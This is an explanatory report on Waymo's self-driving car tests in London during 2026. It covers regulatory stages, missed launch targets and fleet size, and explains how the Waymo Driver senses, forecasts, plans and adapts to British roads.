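# Waymo's autonomous driving tests in London

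## What did Waymo start doing in London in April 2026, and what has happened since?

Waymo is the self-driving car company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent. On 14 April 2026 it announced that its cars had begun to drive themselves on public roads in London, with a trained person at the wheel to take over when needed. Before that, people had driven the cars manually for about four months. Waymo aims to run a taxi service with nobody at the wheel. It said it intended to open one in London in 2026 but had not done so by early December.

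The cars are Jaguar I-Paces, electric cars made by the British manufacturer Jaguar Land Rover. Waymo adds its own sensors, computers and software, which together it calls the Waymo Driver. The name refers to this system, not to the person in the front seat.

### Waymo in the United States

Waymo has worked on automated driving for more than 17 years. Its established business is in the United States, where it grew quickly in 2026. Leggett (2026), in *Waymo starts autonomous drive testing in London*, counted 11 American cities in mid-April. Waymo then opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September and in Las Vegas within a fortnight, as Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*. Together with the earlier 11, those four would account for the "15+" cities that Waymo listed on its London web page at the end of November.

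On the same page, Waymo says it provides more than 500,000 trips a week. It was already giving that figure in April, so it may be out of date, but public records make it plausible. The California regulator's data show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). TaxiPoint reported that the American fleet had passed 3,000 vehicles by the middle of the year, and by one estimate Waymo was handling about a quarter of San Francisco's ride-hailing journeys.

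None of this makes money yet. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February 2026, but the Alphabet division that contains it lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). The division also includes other young businesses, so the loss is not all Waymo's.

### Three stages, and two kinds of taxi

Waymo is entering London in three stages, which differ in who drives. In the first, manual driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes while the sensors record the streets. In the second, the Waymo Driver controls the car, and the person at the wheel watches and takes over if something goes wrong. This person is usually called a safety driver, though Waymo prefers "trained specialist". In the third, driverless stage, passengers ride with nobody at the wheel. Sky News' *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this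 year'* (2026) set out this sequence in January and added that the second stage has to follow the government's code of practice for trials.

Press coverage often confuses the three stages. Road Safety GB's *Waymo aims for September launch for driverless taxis* (2026) described a safety driver operating the cars in January, when people were still doing all the driving. Headlines such as The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026) can use "driverless" for cars with someone in the front seat. Waymo uses "fully autonomous" only for the third stage.

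A robotaxi is a car that takes paying passengers while an automated system drives, even if a safety driver is on board. London has had robotaxis in this sense since the start of September 2026, when Uber and the British company Wayve began a small service with safety drivers. Waymo's London cars are not yet robotaxis because they carry no paying passengers.

Transport for London (TfL), the Mayor's transport authority, licenses two kinds of taxi. Black cabs can pick up anyone who hails them in the street, while private hire vehicles, or minicabs, must be booked in advance. Most cars on Uber's app are minicabs. Waymo's passengers would book through an app, much like minicab passengers, but the law requires a private hire vehicle to have a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Waymo has therefore chosen a new national licence, the automated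 passenger services (APS) permit, which the government can grant for London only if TfL consents.

### From the announcement to the first self-driving

On 15 October 2025, Waymo announced that it intended to offer rides in London "with no human behind the wheel" in 2026, with Moove as its partner for running the fleet. Heidi Alexander, the Transport Secretary, welcomed the plan as part of a piloting scheme that the government was still proposing. London was to be Waymo's second city abroad, after Tokyo, and its first in Europe. The company already had engineers in London and Oxford working on simulation.

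Fortune (2025) reported that small pilots with passengers could begin in spring 2026, but that a wider rollout would have to wait until the Automated Vehicles Act, passed in 2024, took full effect in the second half of 2027. Waymo's promise of rides in 2026 therefore depended on the pilots.

Accounts disagree about when the cars first appeared. Koopman's article in the newspaper City AM, *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, says Waymo has been testing "since last autumn", but Leggett dates the manual driving from December. Waymo's statements support December. On 8 December 2025 it posted on X that it was "now driving in London" (quoted in LBC's *Waymo's self-driving robotaxis arrive in London ahead of 2026 UK launch*), with a picture of a Jaguar passing the Abbey Road zebra crossing. Waymo later linked to that post when it described its manual driving on its London page.

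The autumn date probably comes from Waymo's October announcement that it would start testing within weeks, as Transport Topics' *Waymo Plans to Bring Its Driverless Taxis to London in 2026* reported. A car or two may have been on the road shortly before the post, but Waymo reported none there in October or November.

At a launch event at the London Transport Museum on 28 January 2026, Waymo said that it would start a pilot service in April and that the public might be able to ride as soon as September. Both dates depended on the government changing the regulations, but it had set no exact date for doing so. By the next morning, Waymo sounded less definite. Sky News heard "Q4" (October to December) mentioned, and Waymo's spokesperson Ethan Teicher would say only that the company meant to open to riders "later this year", if the approvals came.

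According to Waymo (2026), before the change of 14 April it had tested the Waymo Driver on a closed course, and local professionals had manually driven tens of thousands of miles on London roads. Waymo had used that mileage to build a simulated London in which to train the system. The company also cited its American record, which by its own analysis shows 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers have. Semafor's *Waymo pilots autonomous cars in London* quoted a co-founder as saying that the driving software was "generalizing very well". The co-founder was speaking in the first days of the tests, and Waymo's announcement included no London results to check the claim against.

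Passers-by would have noticed very little. The cars looked the same and still had a person in the driver's seat, which is on the left because the cars come from the American fleet. Waymo did not need the city's agreement for this step. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) points out that the government permits the testing of self-driving cars and TfL has no say in it. (The London Assembly is the elected body that scrutinises the Mayor.) A company needs TfL's agreement only to carry passengers with no driver.

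### How many cars, where, and who runs them

Published counts of Waymo's London fleet range from 24 to about 100, mostly because they were made at different times. Sky News and Eastern Eye both reported 24 cars in January. *London watchdog investigates robotaxi plans amid public safety concerns* (Visavadia, 2026) still gave the figure as 24 "human-operated" cars on 31 May, more than six weeks after Waymo had announced that its cars were driving themselves.

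The higher number, about 100 cars, comes from Saswat Panigrahi, Waymo's chief product officer, in Koopman's article of early June. "When you have 100 cars, you have to integrate with local police," Panigrahi said, and then mentioned the ambulance and other emergency services. He seems to be describing London, but he could be speaking generally about what a fleet of that size requires. This is the best available figure for the summer of 2026, but it is uncertain. Waymo's own posts about London give no count.

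The test area was to cover 259 square kilometres, or about 100 square miles, according to newmobility.news' *Waymo to launch self-driving taxis in London in 2026* (2025). That is roughly a sixth of Greater London. Waymo later said it would test in 19 of the 32 boroughs and the City of London, which are listed in Highways News' *Waymo announces 19 London Boroughs (and the City of London)*. They stretch from Ealing in the west to Redbridge and Barking and Dagenham in the east, and include all of central London. Together they cover more than 200 square miles, so either the cars use only parts of them or the test area has grown since October 2025. Testing typically runs 24 hours a day, seven days a week.

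Panigrahi said the passenger service would start "in a smaller area with a few cars" and expand slowly. Teicher had said much the same in January, without naming the area, and called the planned fleet "a drop in the bucket" compared with London's existing ride-hailing market.

Moove's job is to support the rollout and daily running of the service, and TaxiPoint noted that the company already had experience in London's private hire trade. In April, Waymo said it was setting up several service centres across the city with its operations partners. It has since put its local investment at "tens of millions of pounds" and promised hundreds of British jobs, including maintenance technicians, facilities managers and test drivers.

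### After April

Most of the events reported since the April announcement have been government and committee proceedings. In May, the government opened applications for APS permits, and the London Assembly Transport Committee began an inquiry into self-driving passenger vehicles. The London Assembly's *How safe are robocabs* (2026), which announced the committee's 24 June hearing, lists Ben Loewenstein, Waymo's head of policy for the UK and Europe, as a witness.

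A month later techUK (2026), a trade body for technology companies, wrote that applications for pilots were "now under consideration" and that self-driving passenger services would be running in London that year if TfL approved. It did not name the applicants. Waymo may well have been one of them, but it has not announced an application.

Waymo did not launch its public service in September, the month it had named. Popa reported that by late August the authorities had completed none of the approvals a driverless service needs, and in mid-September no company had permission to sell such rides in London. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, ruled out a launch in 2026. Anonymous sources had earlier told the Financial Times that TfL was to blame because it had not produced the guidelines companies were waiting for. Kersley, who spoke to TfL insiders as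 well as the companies, blamed a mixture of infighting at TfL, technical trouble and politics at City Hall.

Waymo carried on preparing. In its "Vision for London", it confirmed that it would seek an APS permit and said it was ready to work with London "to earn its consent". The document must date from the autumn, because it mentions service in 15 cities. Waymo also set up an advisory network of ten British organisations, most of them disability charities, including the Royal National Institute of Blind People and Guide Dogs. In October it took out a $5 billion loan, its first of this kind, partly to speed up expansion in London and Tokyo, according to 商傳媒's *Waymo自動駕駛營收成長虧損擴大 Alphabet仍重金投資AI* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign business reports. This suggests that Waymo was not about to abandon London.

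The Transport Committee published its findings the same month. It reported that no fully autonomous passenger service had launched in Europe yet, and that several companies were testing in London, hoping to carry passengers before the end of the year. It also reported that TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide about consent, but had not said when the guidance would come.

### The targets and the outcome

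| Waymo's target | When Waymo gave it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver within weeks | October 2025 | Manual driving from December 2025; self-driving with a safety driver from April 2026 |
| A pilot in April 2026 | January 2026 | Self-driving began that month, without paying passengers |
| Public service as soon as September 2026 | January 2026 | Not open |
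| Driverless rides in 2026 | October 2025, repeated in April 2026 | None reported |

Whether Waymo met its April target depends on what it had promised. Auto Express' *Look out London* described the January announcement as "pilot testing", and by that description Waymo was on time. Road Safety GB described it as a "pilot service", which Popa later took to mean a pilot with passengers. Popa's reading fits the wording better, since people do not usually call a car with no customers a service. It also fits the scheme the government was offering at the time, which was for passenger pilots. If it is right, Waymo missed its April target as well as its September one.

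As of early December 2026, public reports show no driverless Waymo run in London, no permit and no new launch date. On 1 November, EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) described London's rollout as still limited, with licensed drivers in the Uber and Wayve cars. In late November, Waymo's London page still included the sentence "We are not yet offering commercial rides". Parts of the page are out of date, with references to five American cities and to London trials that will "soon begin". It would be weak evidence on its own, but the dated reports agree with it.

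Less than four weeks remained to meet the 2026 target. TfL has up to six weeks to answer once the government formally asks for its consent, so a request made on 5 December might not be answered until 16 January 2027. Unless the process is much further along than anyone has disclosed, Waymo will not carry its first driverless passengers in London until 2027 at the earliest. When people ask when they can ride, the company now says "as soon as we can".

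## How does the Waymo Driver see the road and decide what to do?

The Waymo Driver's sensors measure the car's surroundings. Its software then works out where the car is, identifies other road users, predicts how they will move and plans a path for the next few seconds. A separate check can reject that path. The process repeats a moment later with new measurements. Nearly all the public detail about the design comes from Waymo.

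On an ordinary London street, the Waymo Driver might have to decide whether to give way to a cyclist. In this example, the car is driving at 20 mph along a two-way street lined with parked cars. Forty metres ahead, a six-metre van has stopped on the car's side to unload, leaving room for one vehicle to pass. A cyclist is coming the other way at about 11 mph and is 40 metres beyond the van. Under the Highway Code, the driver whose side is blocked should give way. But if the car kept its speed, it would just get through first, with about seven metres between its front bumper and the cyclist as it cleared the van.

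### What the sensors measure

London's Jaguars carry the fifth generation of Waymo's hardware, which Waymo (2020) designed around three main kinds of sensor. Cameras record colour and fine detail, so only they can tell a red light from a green one. Waymo says each Jaguar has 29 cameras, and the long-range ones are meant to identify pedestrians and stop signs more than 500 metres away. Others look past the edges of a large vehicle in front, and might detect a cyclist while a van still blocks most of the view ahead.

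Lidar measures distance by sending out millions of laser pulses and timing how long each takes to bounce back. A pulse takes about 270 billionths of a second to reach the van and return. The returns form a three-dimensional picture of the street, by day or night, to a range of more than 300 metres. Four short-range lidars around the sides of the car cover nearby objects and tight gaps. In the example, lidar is the best sensor for measuring whether the car fits between the van and the parked cars opposite.

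Radar does something similar with radio waves. Its picture is coarser, but it measures an object's speed directly, because movement changes the frequency of the returning wave. It also keeps working in rain, fog and snow. Conventional car radar tracks moving objects well. Waymo designed its own to also detect objects that are stationary or barely moving, which would help show whether the van is starting to pull away. The cars also have microphones, which can detect a siren and its direction before the emergency vehicle comes into view.

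The Waymo Driver combines cameras, lidar and radar mainly because they fail in different ways. A camera may mistake a reflection in a shop window or a picture on the back of a bus for a real stop sign. Lidar detects the flat glass or the bus instead (Waymo, 2021). If dirt or glare obscures a camera's view, lidar and radar still measure where things are.

The industry has long argued over whether a car needs all this equipment. Tesla is trying to build self-driving cars with cameras alone. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says that in training, visibility was far better with all three sensors than with any of them removed. The article gives no figures, and Waymo has a commercial interest in the claim because it has spent years building its business around all three. Still, the claim is consistent with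 Waymo's design of its sixth-generation system, which is not on the London Jaguars. The company cut the number of cameras by more than half to save money but kept the lidar and radar (Waymo, 2026).

### The map and the car's place on it

The Waymo Driver also has a detailed map of the streets on which it operates. To make this map, people first drive sensor-equipped cars down each street, as they did in London from December 2025. Waymo then turns the lidar recordings into a map of lane lines, kerbs, crossings, signs, traffic lights and speed limits (Waymo, 2020). A shop with a roller shutter and a dropped kerb can look like a driveway, so the map also records which places are driveways, where cars may pull out.

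The map helps the car find its position. Satellite signals are unreliable in tunnels and between tall buildings, so the software compares what the sensors detect with the map. If a kerb and a traffic light both appear half a metre to the left of where they should be, the estimate of the car's position is probably half a metre out. Two motion-sensing units track the car's movement and cross-check each other.

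In the example, the map shows a two-way street, its width and its driveways, but not the van. Anything the sensors detect that is not on the map is likely to be temporary, and the computer can devote more of its processing to it. When a car detects that the road itself has changed, it can take another route and send the change to the rest of the fleet, in some cases after Waymo's mapping team has checked it. The car also uses the map to plan its route before a trip begins, and Waymo tells passengers that the route may change if a street is difficult. If the van blocked the street completely, the obvious solution would be to turn off earlier.

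Maps cost money to make and keep up to date, and some of Waymo's rivals say they can do without them. Waymo has softened its description of the role maps play. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the map a "prior", a starting expectation that the software weighs alongside live sensor data. If this is right, an out-of-date map should cause hesitation more often than a serious mistake.

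### From measurements to road users

The perception software combines the sensors' raw points, pixels and echoes, groups those that belong to the same object, and labels the object as a van, a cyclist or a pedestrian. It then tracks each object from one moment to the next. Tracking matters as much as labelling because a single snapshot of a cyclist would not show whether the rider was speeding up, slowing down or swerving around a pothole.

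Some of the most important objects are out of sight. If a car disappears behind a lorry, the software keeps a record that it may still be there. Waymo also limits the car's speed according to how far the sensors can see, so it should slow down on a blind bend even if nothing has appeared. The same rule applies beside the van. The Jaguar's sensors can't see through the van, and someone carrying a parcel could step out from in front of it, so the car would have a reason to slow down even without the cyclist.

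### Forecasting and planning together

The car now has to estimate what the cyclist will do, which depends partly on what the car does. The cyclist will probably ride through if the car slows, but may brake if the car pulls out. A forecast that assumed the cyclist was on a fixed course would not account for this effect.

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed public account of Waymo's approach, describes models that Waymo researchers trained to forecast several road users at once. The models take in five seconds of data on each road user's position, heading, speed and dimensions, along with the state of the traffic lights and the shape of the road, and predict the next 11 seconds. In the example, that is just long enough to cover the cyclist, who needs about nine seconds to get past the van.

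The method resembles the way a chatbot writes. A language model produces a sentence one piece at a time, and each new piece depends on those before it. Here each piece is a small movement by one road user, chosen from a fixed list. The models work in half-second steps, with eight road users at a time. The probability of a whole future is the product of the probabilities of all these movements:

$$p(A_1,\dots,A_T \mid S)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{m=1}^{M}p(a_t^m \mid A_{<t},S)$$

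Here $S$ is the scene, $a_t^m$ is the movement of road user $m$ at step $t$, and $A_{<t}$ is everyone's earlier movements. Road users move independently within a step, but at the next step each can respond to what the others have just done. For example, if the car edges out at one step, a cyclist becomes more likely to brake at the next.

Running the model once gives one possible future. To turn futures into a plan, the researchers adapted the model to produce paths for the car alone along a given route, and ran it 128 times. They then picked the path $y_i$ with the lowest score:

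$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_j \mathrm{ADE}(y_i,y_j)-\alpha\Big(\mathrm{Progress}(y_i)-\frac{1}{R}\sum_j \mathrm{Progress}(y_j)\Big)$$

$R$ is the number of paths, 128. The first term is the path's average distance from all the others, so paths in a large cluster score well. The second term improves the score of a path that gets further along the route than average, and $\alpha$ sets the size of this effect.

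Suppose, for example, that 96 of the 128 paths wait for the cyclist and 32 go first. The paths within each group are identical, the two groups are eight metres apart on average, and the paths that go first end up 16 metres further along. Waiting then scores $2+4\alpha$ and going first scores $6-12\alpha$, so the car waits if $\alpha$ is below 0.25 and goes first if it is above. A low $\alpha$ can therefore make the car timid and a high one pushy. The researchers set $\alpha$ separately for each model so that the ratio of times the car got well ahead of a human driver to times it fell well behind was about the same for every model.

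In their simulator, the car followed only the first tenth of a second of each chosen plan before the software made a new one. If the cyclist stopped and waved the car through, the next few plans could reflect that.

The formula has no term for collisions. The model avoids crashes because the human drivers in its training data avoided them. A learned planner of this kind would need something else to catch its mistakes. Waymo has not said whether its cars choose a path this way.

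### The Waymo Foundation Model

Waymo's early software had a separate model for each job, such as detecting pedestrians or detecting when a light turned green. Over the years, Waymo has moved to fewer, larger models. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the current design, called the Waymo Foundation Model. Its fast and slow parts both feed a third, which produces forecasts and a driving plan.

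The fast part, the Sensor Fusion Encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces a list of objects, along with "embeddings", long strings of numbers that carry unlabelled information about the scene. The slow part is a vision-language model, a type of AI that handles images and text together, and it interprets unusual scenes. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general AI model, then refined it on driving data. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside an open lane. The lane is physically clear, but the slow part can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.

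The third part, the World Decoder, uses both streams to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths for the car. It also produces map data and signals for the later safety check.

Waymo does not use the slower part of its system, a vision-language model, to control the car directly. The company says such models are too slow for real-time control and, on their own, poor at spatial reasoning. This division could work well when a van is unloading. An unloading van and one queuing in traffic may have the same shape, position and speed, but the car should go around the unloading van and wait behind the queuing one. A vision-language model can use evidence such as open rear doors and a person with a trolley to tell them apart, and its answer can arrive a little late without harm. If a cyclist swerves, the faster part of the system has to respond.

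This design is a compromise between two older ones. In a modular system, engineers decide what each part passes to the next, and later parts can't use anything they leave out. In a pure end-to-end system, one network turns raw sensor data directly into driving commands, which makes it hard to find out why the car did something. Waymo trains the parts of its system together, so training can use errors in the final path to correct the perception software too. The system also keeps an explicit list of objects and road features, which other software can check.

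EMMA, a Waymo research model from 2024, was closer to the end-to-end approach. *Waymo's EMMA* (Hwang, 2025) described how the model turned camera video and written route instructions into a series of future positions for the car. EMMA is best treated as a step towards the present system, which also uses lidar and radar.

The full Foundation Model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains large "teacher" models and uses them to train smaller "students", a technique called distillation. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs, which usually works better than training a small model from scratch. The student in the car has the same basic structure as its teacher. Other students, trained from the same base, run the company's simulations and grade its driving.

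Size matters because the onboard computer must turn sensor data into commands with a very short, predictable delay, as Waymo stressed in *A look under our trunk* (2026). On the newest hardware, a chip Waymo designed cleans up the raw data before the driving models receive it, for instance by reducing noise in low light, according to The Next Web's *Waymo built its own robotaxi chip and published its supplier list*.

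### Do bigger models drive better?

Language models improve fairly predictably as developers give them more data and computing power. Baniodeh and colleagues tested whether the same is true of driving. They used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles, and excluded any driving the cars did themselves. They trained 84 models on this data, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The smallest took very roughly $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations to train, and the largest computing budget was more than a hundred times that.

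The models did improve predictably. The researchers measured training error by how little probability a model gave to what the road users really did next. It fell with computing power $C$ along the curve

$$L(C)=aC^{b}+L_\infty$$

where $b$ is negative and $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of extra computing would get below. The floor may be real, because some human behaviour is unpredictable. It may also come from the study itself, which used overlapping training examples and a fairly basic description of each scene. The researchers could not tell which.

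They also worked out how best to use more computing power. The ideal number of parameters grew as $C^{0.63 \pm 0.08}$ and the ideal number of training examples as $C^{0.44 \pm 0.06}$, where $C$ is the computing power used for training. With ten times the computing power, the ideal model is about 4.3 times as large and needs about 2.8 times as many examples. For any given amount of computing power, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. The smaller size suits Waymo because a small model can run quickly in a car. It also means that the company needs a great deal of driving data.

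Better prediction does not always mean better driving. A forecast can be close on average but wrong at a critical moment, and several earlier studies had found little connection between prediction accuracy and driving performance, so the researchers measured both. To test prediction, they reduced 64 predicted futures to 12 and measured how far the closest one was from the path the road user actually took. To test driving, they let the models drive in 30-second simulations. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had.

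Both results improved as the models grew. The evidence is better than in most earlier comparisons because the researchers changed little besides the models' scale. But they caution that their budgets covered too narrow a range to establish a law for either measure. The second test also gives a collision the same weight as waiting too long behind a van. It measures how closely the car imitates a competent human, so it cannot show how many crashes a larger model would prevent.

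The research also found that a small model can match a larger one by generating more possible futures, up to a point where the larger model needs less computation. Models can also learn from recordings of other road users. For training the car's own driving, ten miles of these recordings were as useful as two to three miles of demonstrations by a Waymo employee. All the recordings came from Waymo's own cars, so footage from elsewhere might be less useful.

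### The checks on the path

Waymo says a separate onboard safety system tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. If the planner decided to go ahead of the cyclist, the seven-metre margin should cause this system to reject the path.

Thirumalai argues that the extra layer is needed because even the best AI models still make things up, and a car cannot undo a mistake and try again. Waymo says it tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Tesla, Waabi and Wayve (Uber's partner in London) are developing such systems. Axios pointed out that Waymo already has the safeguards it recommends to regulators, while newer rivals would have to build them. This does not make the argument wrong, but Waymo's posts include no figures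 for how often the safety system rejects a path or how many of those rejections are correct. The checker also uses AI, so it can presumably make mistakes too.

The car also has backups for its main computer, steering, braking and electrical power. The second computer runs all the time and can bring the car to a safe stop if the first one fails. Independent collision-avoidance systems monitor the road in front of and behind the car, and can brake if the main system does not respond.

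### When staff give advice

When the software cannot decide what to do, the car can send a request to remote assistance, staff in an operations centre who answer questions about the scene. It might do this if the cyclist has left, the van's driver has gone into a building, and the car can only get past by crossing the entrance to a driveway.

Staff can watch live video from the car, rewind it and look at a three-dimensional view of what the sensors have detected. Most requests are questions, such as which lane a row of cones is meant to close. In harder cases, staff can tell the car to use a particular lane or draw a path for it to consider. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) includes a case similar to the one above, in which a truck and a Waymo car met on a blocked, narrow street. The car does not normally drive over private driveways, and staff guided it to make more room so the truck could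 get through.

Staff cannot steer, accelerate or brake the car. It keeps driving or stays stopped while it waits for an answer, and it can reject the advice. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. The one partial exception is that specially trained staff can prompt a stopped car on a fast road to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, though by February 2026 nobody had used this outside training. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

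These details come from the companies' letters to Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating the practice. His office published the letters (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), and Waymo released the main numbers the same day in *Advice, not control* (2026). About 70 remote assistance staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Roughly half worked in Arizona and Michigan, and half in two cities in the Philippines. Only the American staff handle collisions and other complex events.

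Waymo would not say how often its cars ask for help, and neither would the six other companies that Markey questioned, but its staffing figures limit how much help the cars can get. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo was then carrying more than 400,000 trips a week. Even if the staff never paused, that is less than two minutes per trip, including simple jobs such as checking whether a car is clean. That is too little time for people to be secretly driving the cars, but the figures don't show whether the average trip involves several short questions or none.

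A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way to the remote assistance centres in the US and 250 milliseconds to those in other countries. At 20 mph, a car covers about 2.2 metres in 250 milliseconds. The full exchange takes seconds, including the time a person needs to look and answer. That would be too slow to avoid a cyclist, and Waymo says remote assistance is not used for that.

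*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, criticised Waymo as the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas, who need a local driving licence but not an American one. It noted that no research or federal standard has established how much delay is safe when remote staff advise a car. It also cited a case from the National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

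That case shows the limits of the car's ability to reject advice from staff. If staff suggest a path that a cyclist is blocking, the sensors can detect the conflict. But the car requests help with a sign when its software can't reliably determine whether the sign applies, so it has less to check a wrong answer against. The onboard safety system is also supposed to enforce traffic law, but it didn't block the advice either.

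For now, the safety driver can take over in London. Once the driver is gone, the car will depend on its connection to remote staff for help with any situation it cannot handle alone. Waymo designs its cars to pull over somewhere safe if the connection fails, which may be hard on a narrow street full of parked cars. The company told Markey that it would use a mix of local and international staff as it expands abroad, but did not say where those advising its London cars would work.

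## How is a system trained in American cities made to drive in London?

Much of what the Waymo Driver learned in the United States still applies in London, where vans, cyclists and pedestrians look roughly the same. But it has to recognise unfamiliar signs and signals, predict how Londoners behave, and obey British traffic law. Waymo has published no figures on how well its preparations for London have worked. The best evidence comes from researchers who have moved much smaller driving models from one city to another.

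### Recognising signs, lights and markings

American speed-limit signs are white rectangles, while British ones are white discs with a red ring. British traffic lights show red and amber together before they turn green. Flashing amber globes on striped poles mark most zebra crossings, where pedestrians have priority without a traffic light.

Some road markings have different meanings in the United States and Britain. In the United States, a yellow line separates traffic going in opposite directions, and a white line separates lanes going the same way. British centre lines are white, and yellow lines along the kerb restrict parking. Software that relied on the American colours would mistake the oncoming lane of a two-way London street for one going the same way. The map reduces this risk because it stores the position of the lanes in advance.

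Maps can't help with emergency vehicles. Saswat Panigrahi, Waymo's chief product officer, told Koopman that sirens and light patterns vary from city to city, and that a flashing light can mean different things in different places. The cars also have to recognise police officers and their hand signals. If someone waves a car through a red light, it can contact remote assistance to check whether that person has the authority to do so.

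Recognition is probably the easiest of the three abilities to transfer. *ScenePilot-4K* (2026) trained vision-language models only on data from countries that drive on the right, then tested them on data from places that drive on the left. The models still understood scenes fairly well, but their choice of what the car should do next worsened most. Waymo uses this type of model only for the slower part of its system, so the result is a rough guide.

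### Predicting what people will do

The map can record every zebra crossing in London, so an opinion article reposted by Cahier de Prépa, a French teaching site, seems to go too far in calling them "far from machine-readable", at least as a claim about finding them. Dealing with the people who use them is harder. Jack Stilgoe, a professor at University College London who studies how societies govern new technology, has said that zebra crossings often involve eye contact between pedestrian and driver. A reader of the news site London Centric objected that the Highway Code simply requires a car to stop once someone is on the crossing.

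The Highway Code also tells drivers to give way to people who are waiting to cross. A car therefore has to distinguish someone who is waiting from someone who has stopped beside the crossing to check a phone. If it gets this wrong, it will either keep stopping for people who don't want to cross or drive past people who should go first.

Londoners may also lawfully cross almost any street wherever they like. American law differs less from this than it used to. Since 2023, police in California, where Waymo provides most of its rides, can fine a jaywalker only for creating an immediate danger of collision. Pedestrians' habits affect the software's forecasts more than the law does. If Londoners step out between parked cars more often than people in Phoenix do, forecasts based on Phoenix will underestimate how often it happens.

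Driving on the left changes where the software has to look for hazards. At a junction, the nearest stream of traffic comes from the right, and cyclists often squeeze between the car and the left-hand kerb. Roundabouts run clockwise, and drivers normally give way to traffic from the right. Wells asked in The Spectator whether a Waymo car could cope with Hyde Park Corner in the rush hour or the Hanger Lane Gyratory, a notoriously busy junction in west London. The company's spokesperson said it could. A computer can apply the priority rule easily enough, but it also has to predict whether an approaching car will leave at the next exit, and drivers don't always signal.

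On many residential streets, parked cars on both sides leave a single lane for traffic in both directions. Two drivers who meet there have to settle who pulls in, often with a small movement, a wave or a flash of the headlights. A car that always reversed for oncoming traffic would be safe in one sense, but it might never reach the end of the street. How assertive the car should be depends on what other drivers expect. *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (2025) argues for tuning driving style by country, because a defensive style can work well among cautious drivers and badly among aggressive ones.

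### Following British rules

Written rules are easier to transfer because engineers can put many of them in the map or in the software that checks each path. A 20 mph limit, common in London, is a number attached to a street. A timed bus lane also needs a timetable, because it may exclude most cars from 7am to 7pm but admit them at night.

A car must not enter a box junction, which is marked with yellow criss-cross lines, unless its exit is clear. The exception is a car turning right that is held up only by oncoming traffic or by other vehicles waiting to turn right. To apply the rule, the system must predict whether the queue on the far side will move in time.

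The software also has to stop following some American driving rules. Most of the United States allows drivers to turn right at a red light after stopping, if the way is clear. In London, the equivalent left turn on red is illegal. A model trained to copy thousands of American turns on red might still plan one, and the safety check would then need to block it.

*GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) tested vision-language models on 5,053 questions about driving in six countries, in some cases with a handbook of traffic rules. The models performed much worse when the handbook came from the wrong country or combined several countries' rules, because they couldn't reliably identify whether a rule applied to the scene. Waymo has an advantage here because the country its London cars drive in is already known.

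### The steering wheel is on the left

*Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London* (Stonham, 2026) includes a photograph of one of Waymo's left-hand-drive I-Paces being tested in the City of London in March. Left-hand-drive cars are legal on British roads.

Having the steering wheel on the left makes little difference to the Waymo Driver, which has sensors on the roof and around the body. It matters more to the safety driver, for as long as there is one, because sitting beside the kerb makes it easy to judge the gap to a parked car but harder to see past a van before pulling out. The people who drove the cars manually had the same view, and they may have edged out further or waited longer than they would have in a right-hand-drive car. Any effect on the training data is likely to be small.

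### From a closed course to London's streets

On a closed course, staff can repeat a dangerous situation without putting the public at risk. The tens of thousands of miles of manual driving on London roads instead gave the system what Waymo called "a baseline of context", by recording the streets and how people use them.

The tens of thousands of miles driven manually in London are very few by Waymo's standards. Its American cars were then driving more than four million miles a week without a driver, so they covered the same distance in a few hours. Waymo used the manual driving to show the system how London differs from American cities, not to teach it to drive from scratch.

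Waymo also trained the system in a simulated London before supervised driving began. Supervised driving is the first stage in which real Londoners respond to how the system drives. A recording of a human driver can show how a cyclist reacted to that driver, but not how the cyclist would have reacted to the system.

Panigrahi said Waymo was avoiding one small street in Shoreditch because it now had enough data from the area. The cars also record how long each road takes to drive, and Waymo is learning that pub-goers sometimes prefer to get out a block away from the door. It planned a similar start in Munich, with mapping and specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

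### Simulating events that nobody has recorded

The simplest driving simulation starts with a log, the recording of a real drive. Engineers load the log, let the latest software drive the simulated car and see what it does. They can then change the scene, for example by making a cyclist faster or moving a parked van.

The basic weakness of log replay is that recorded road users can't react to what the new software does. For example, the car in the original drive may have waited behind a van while a cyclist rode through the gap. If the new software goes first, the recorded cyclist will carry on and ride into the car, though a real cyclist might have braked. The simulation therefore needs road users who react as people do.

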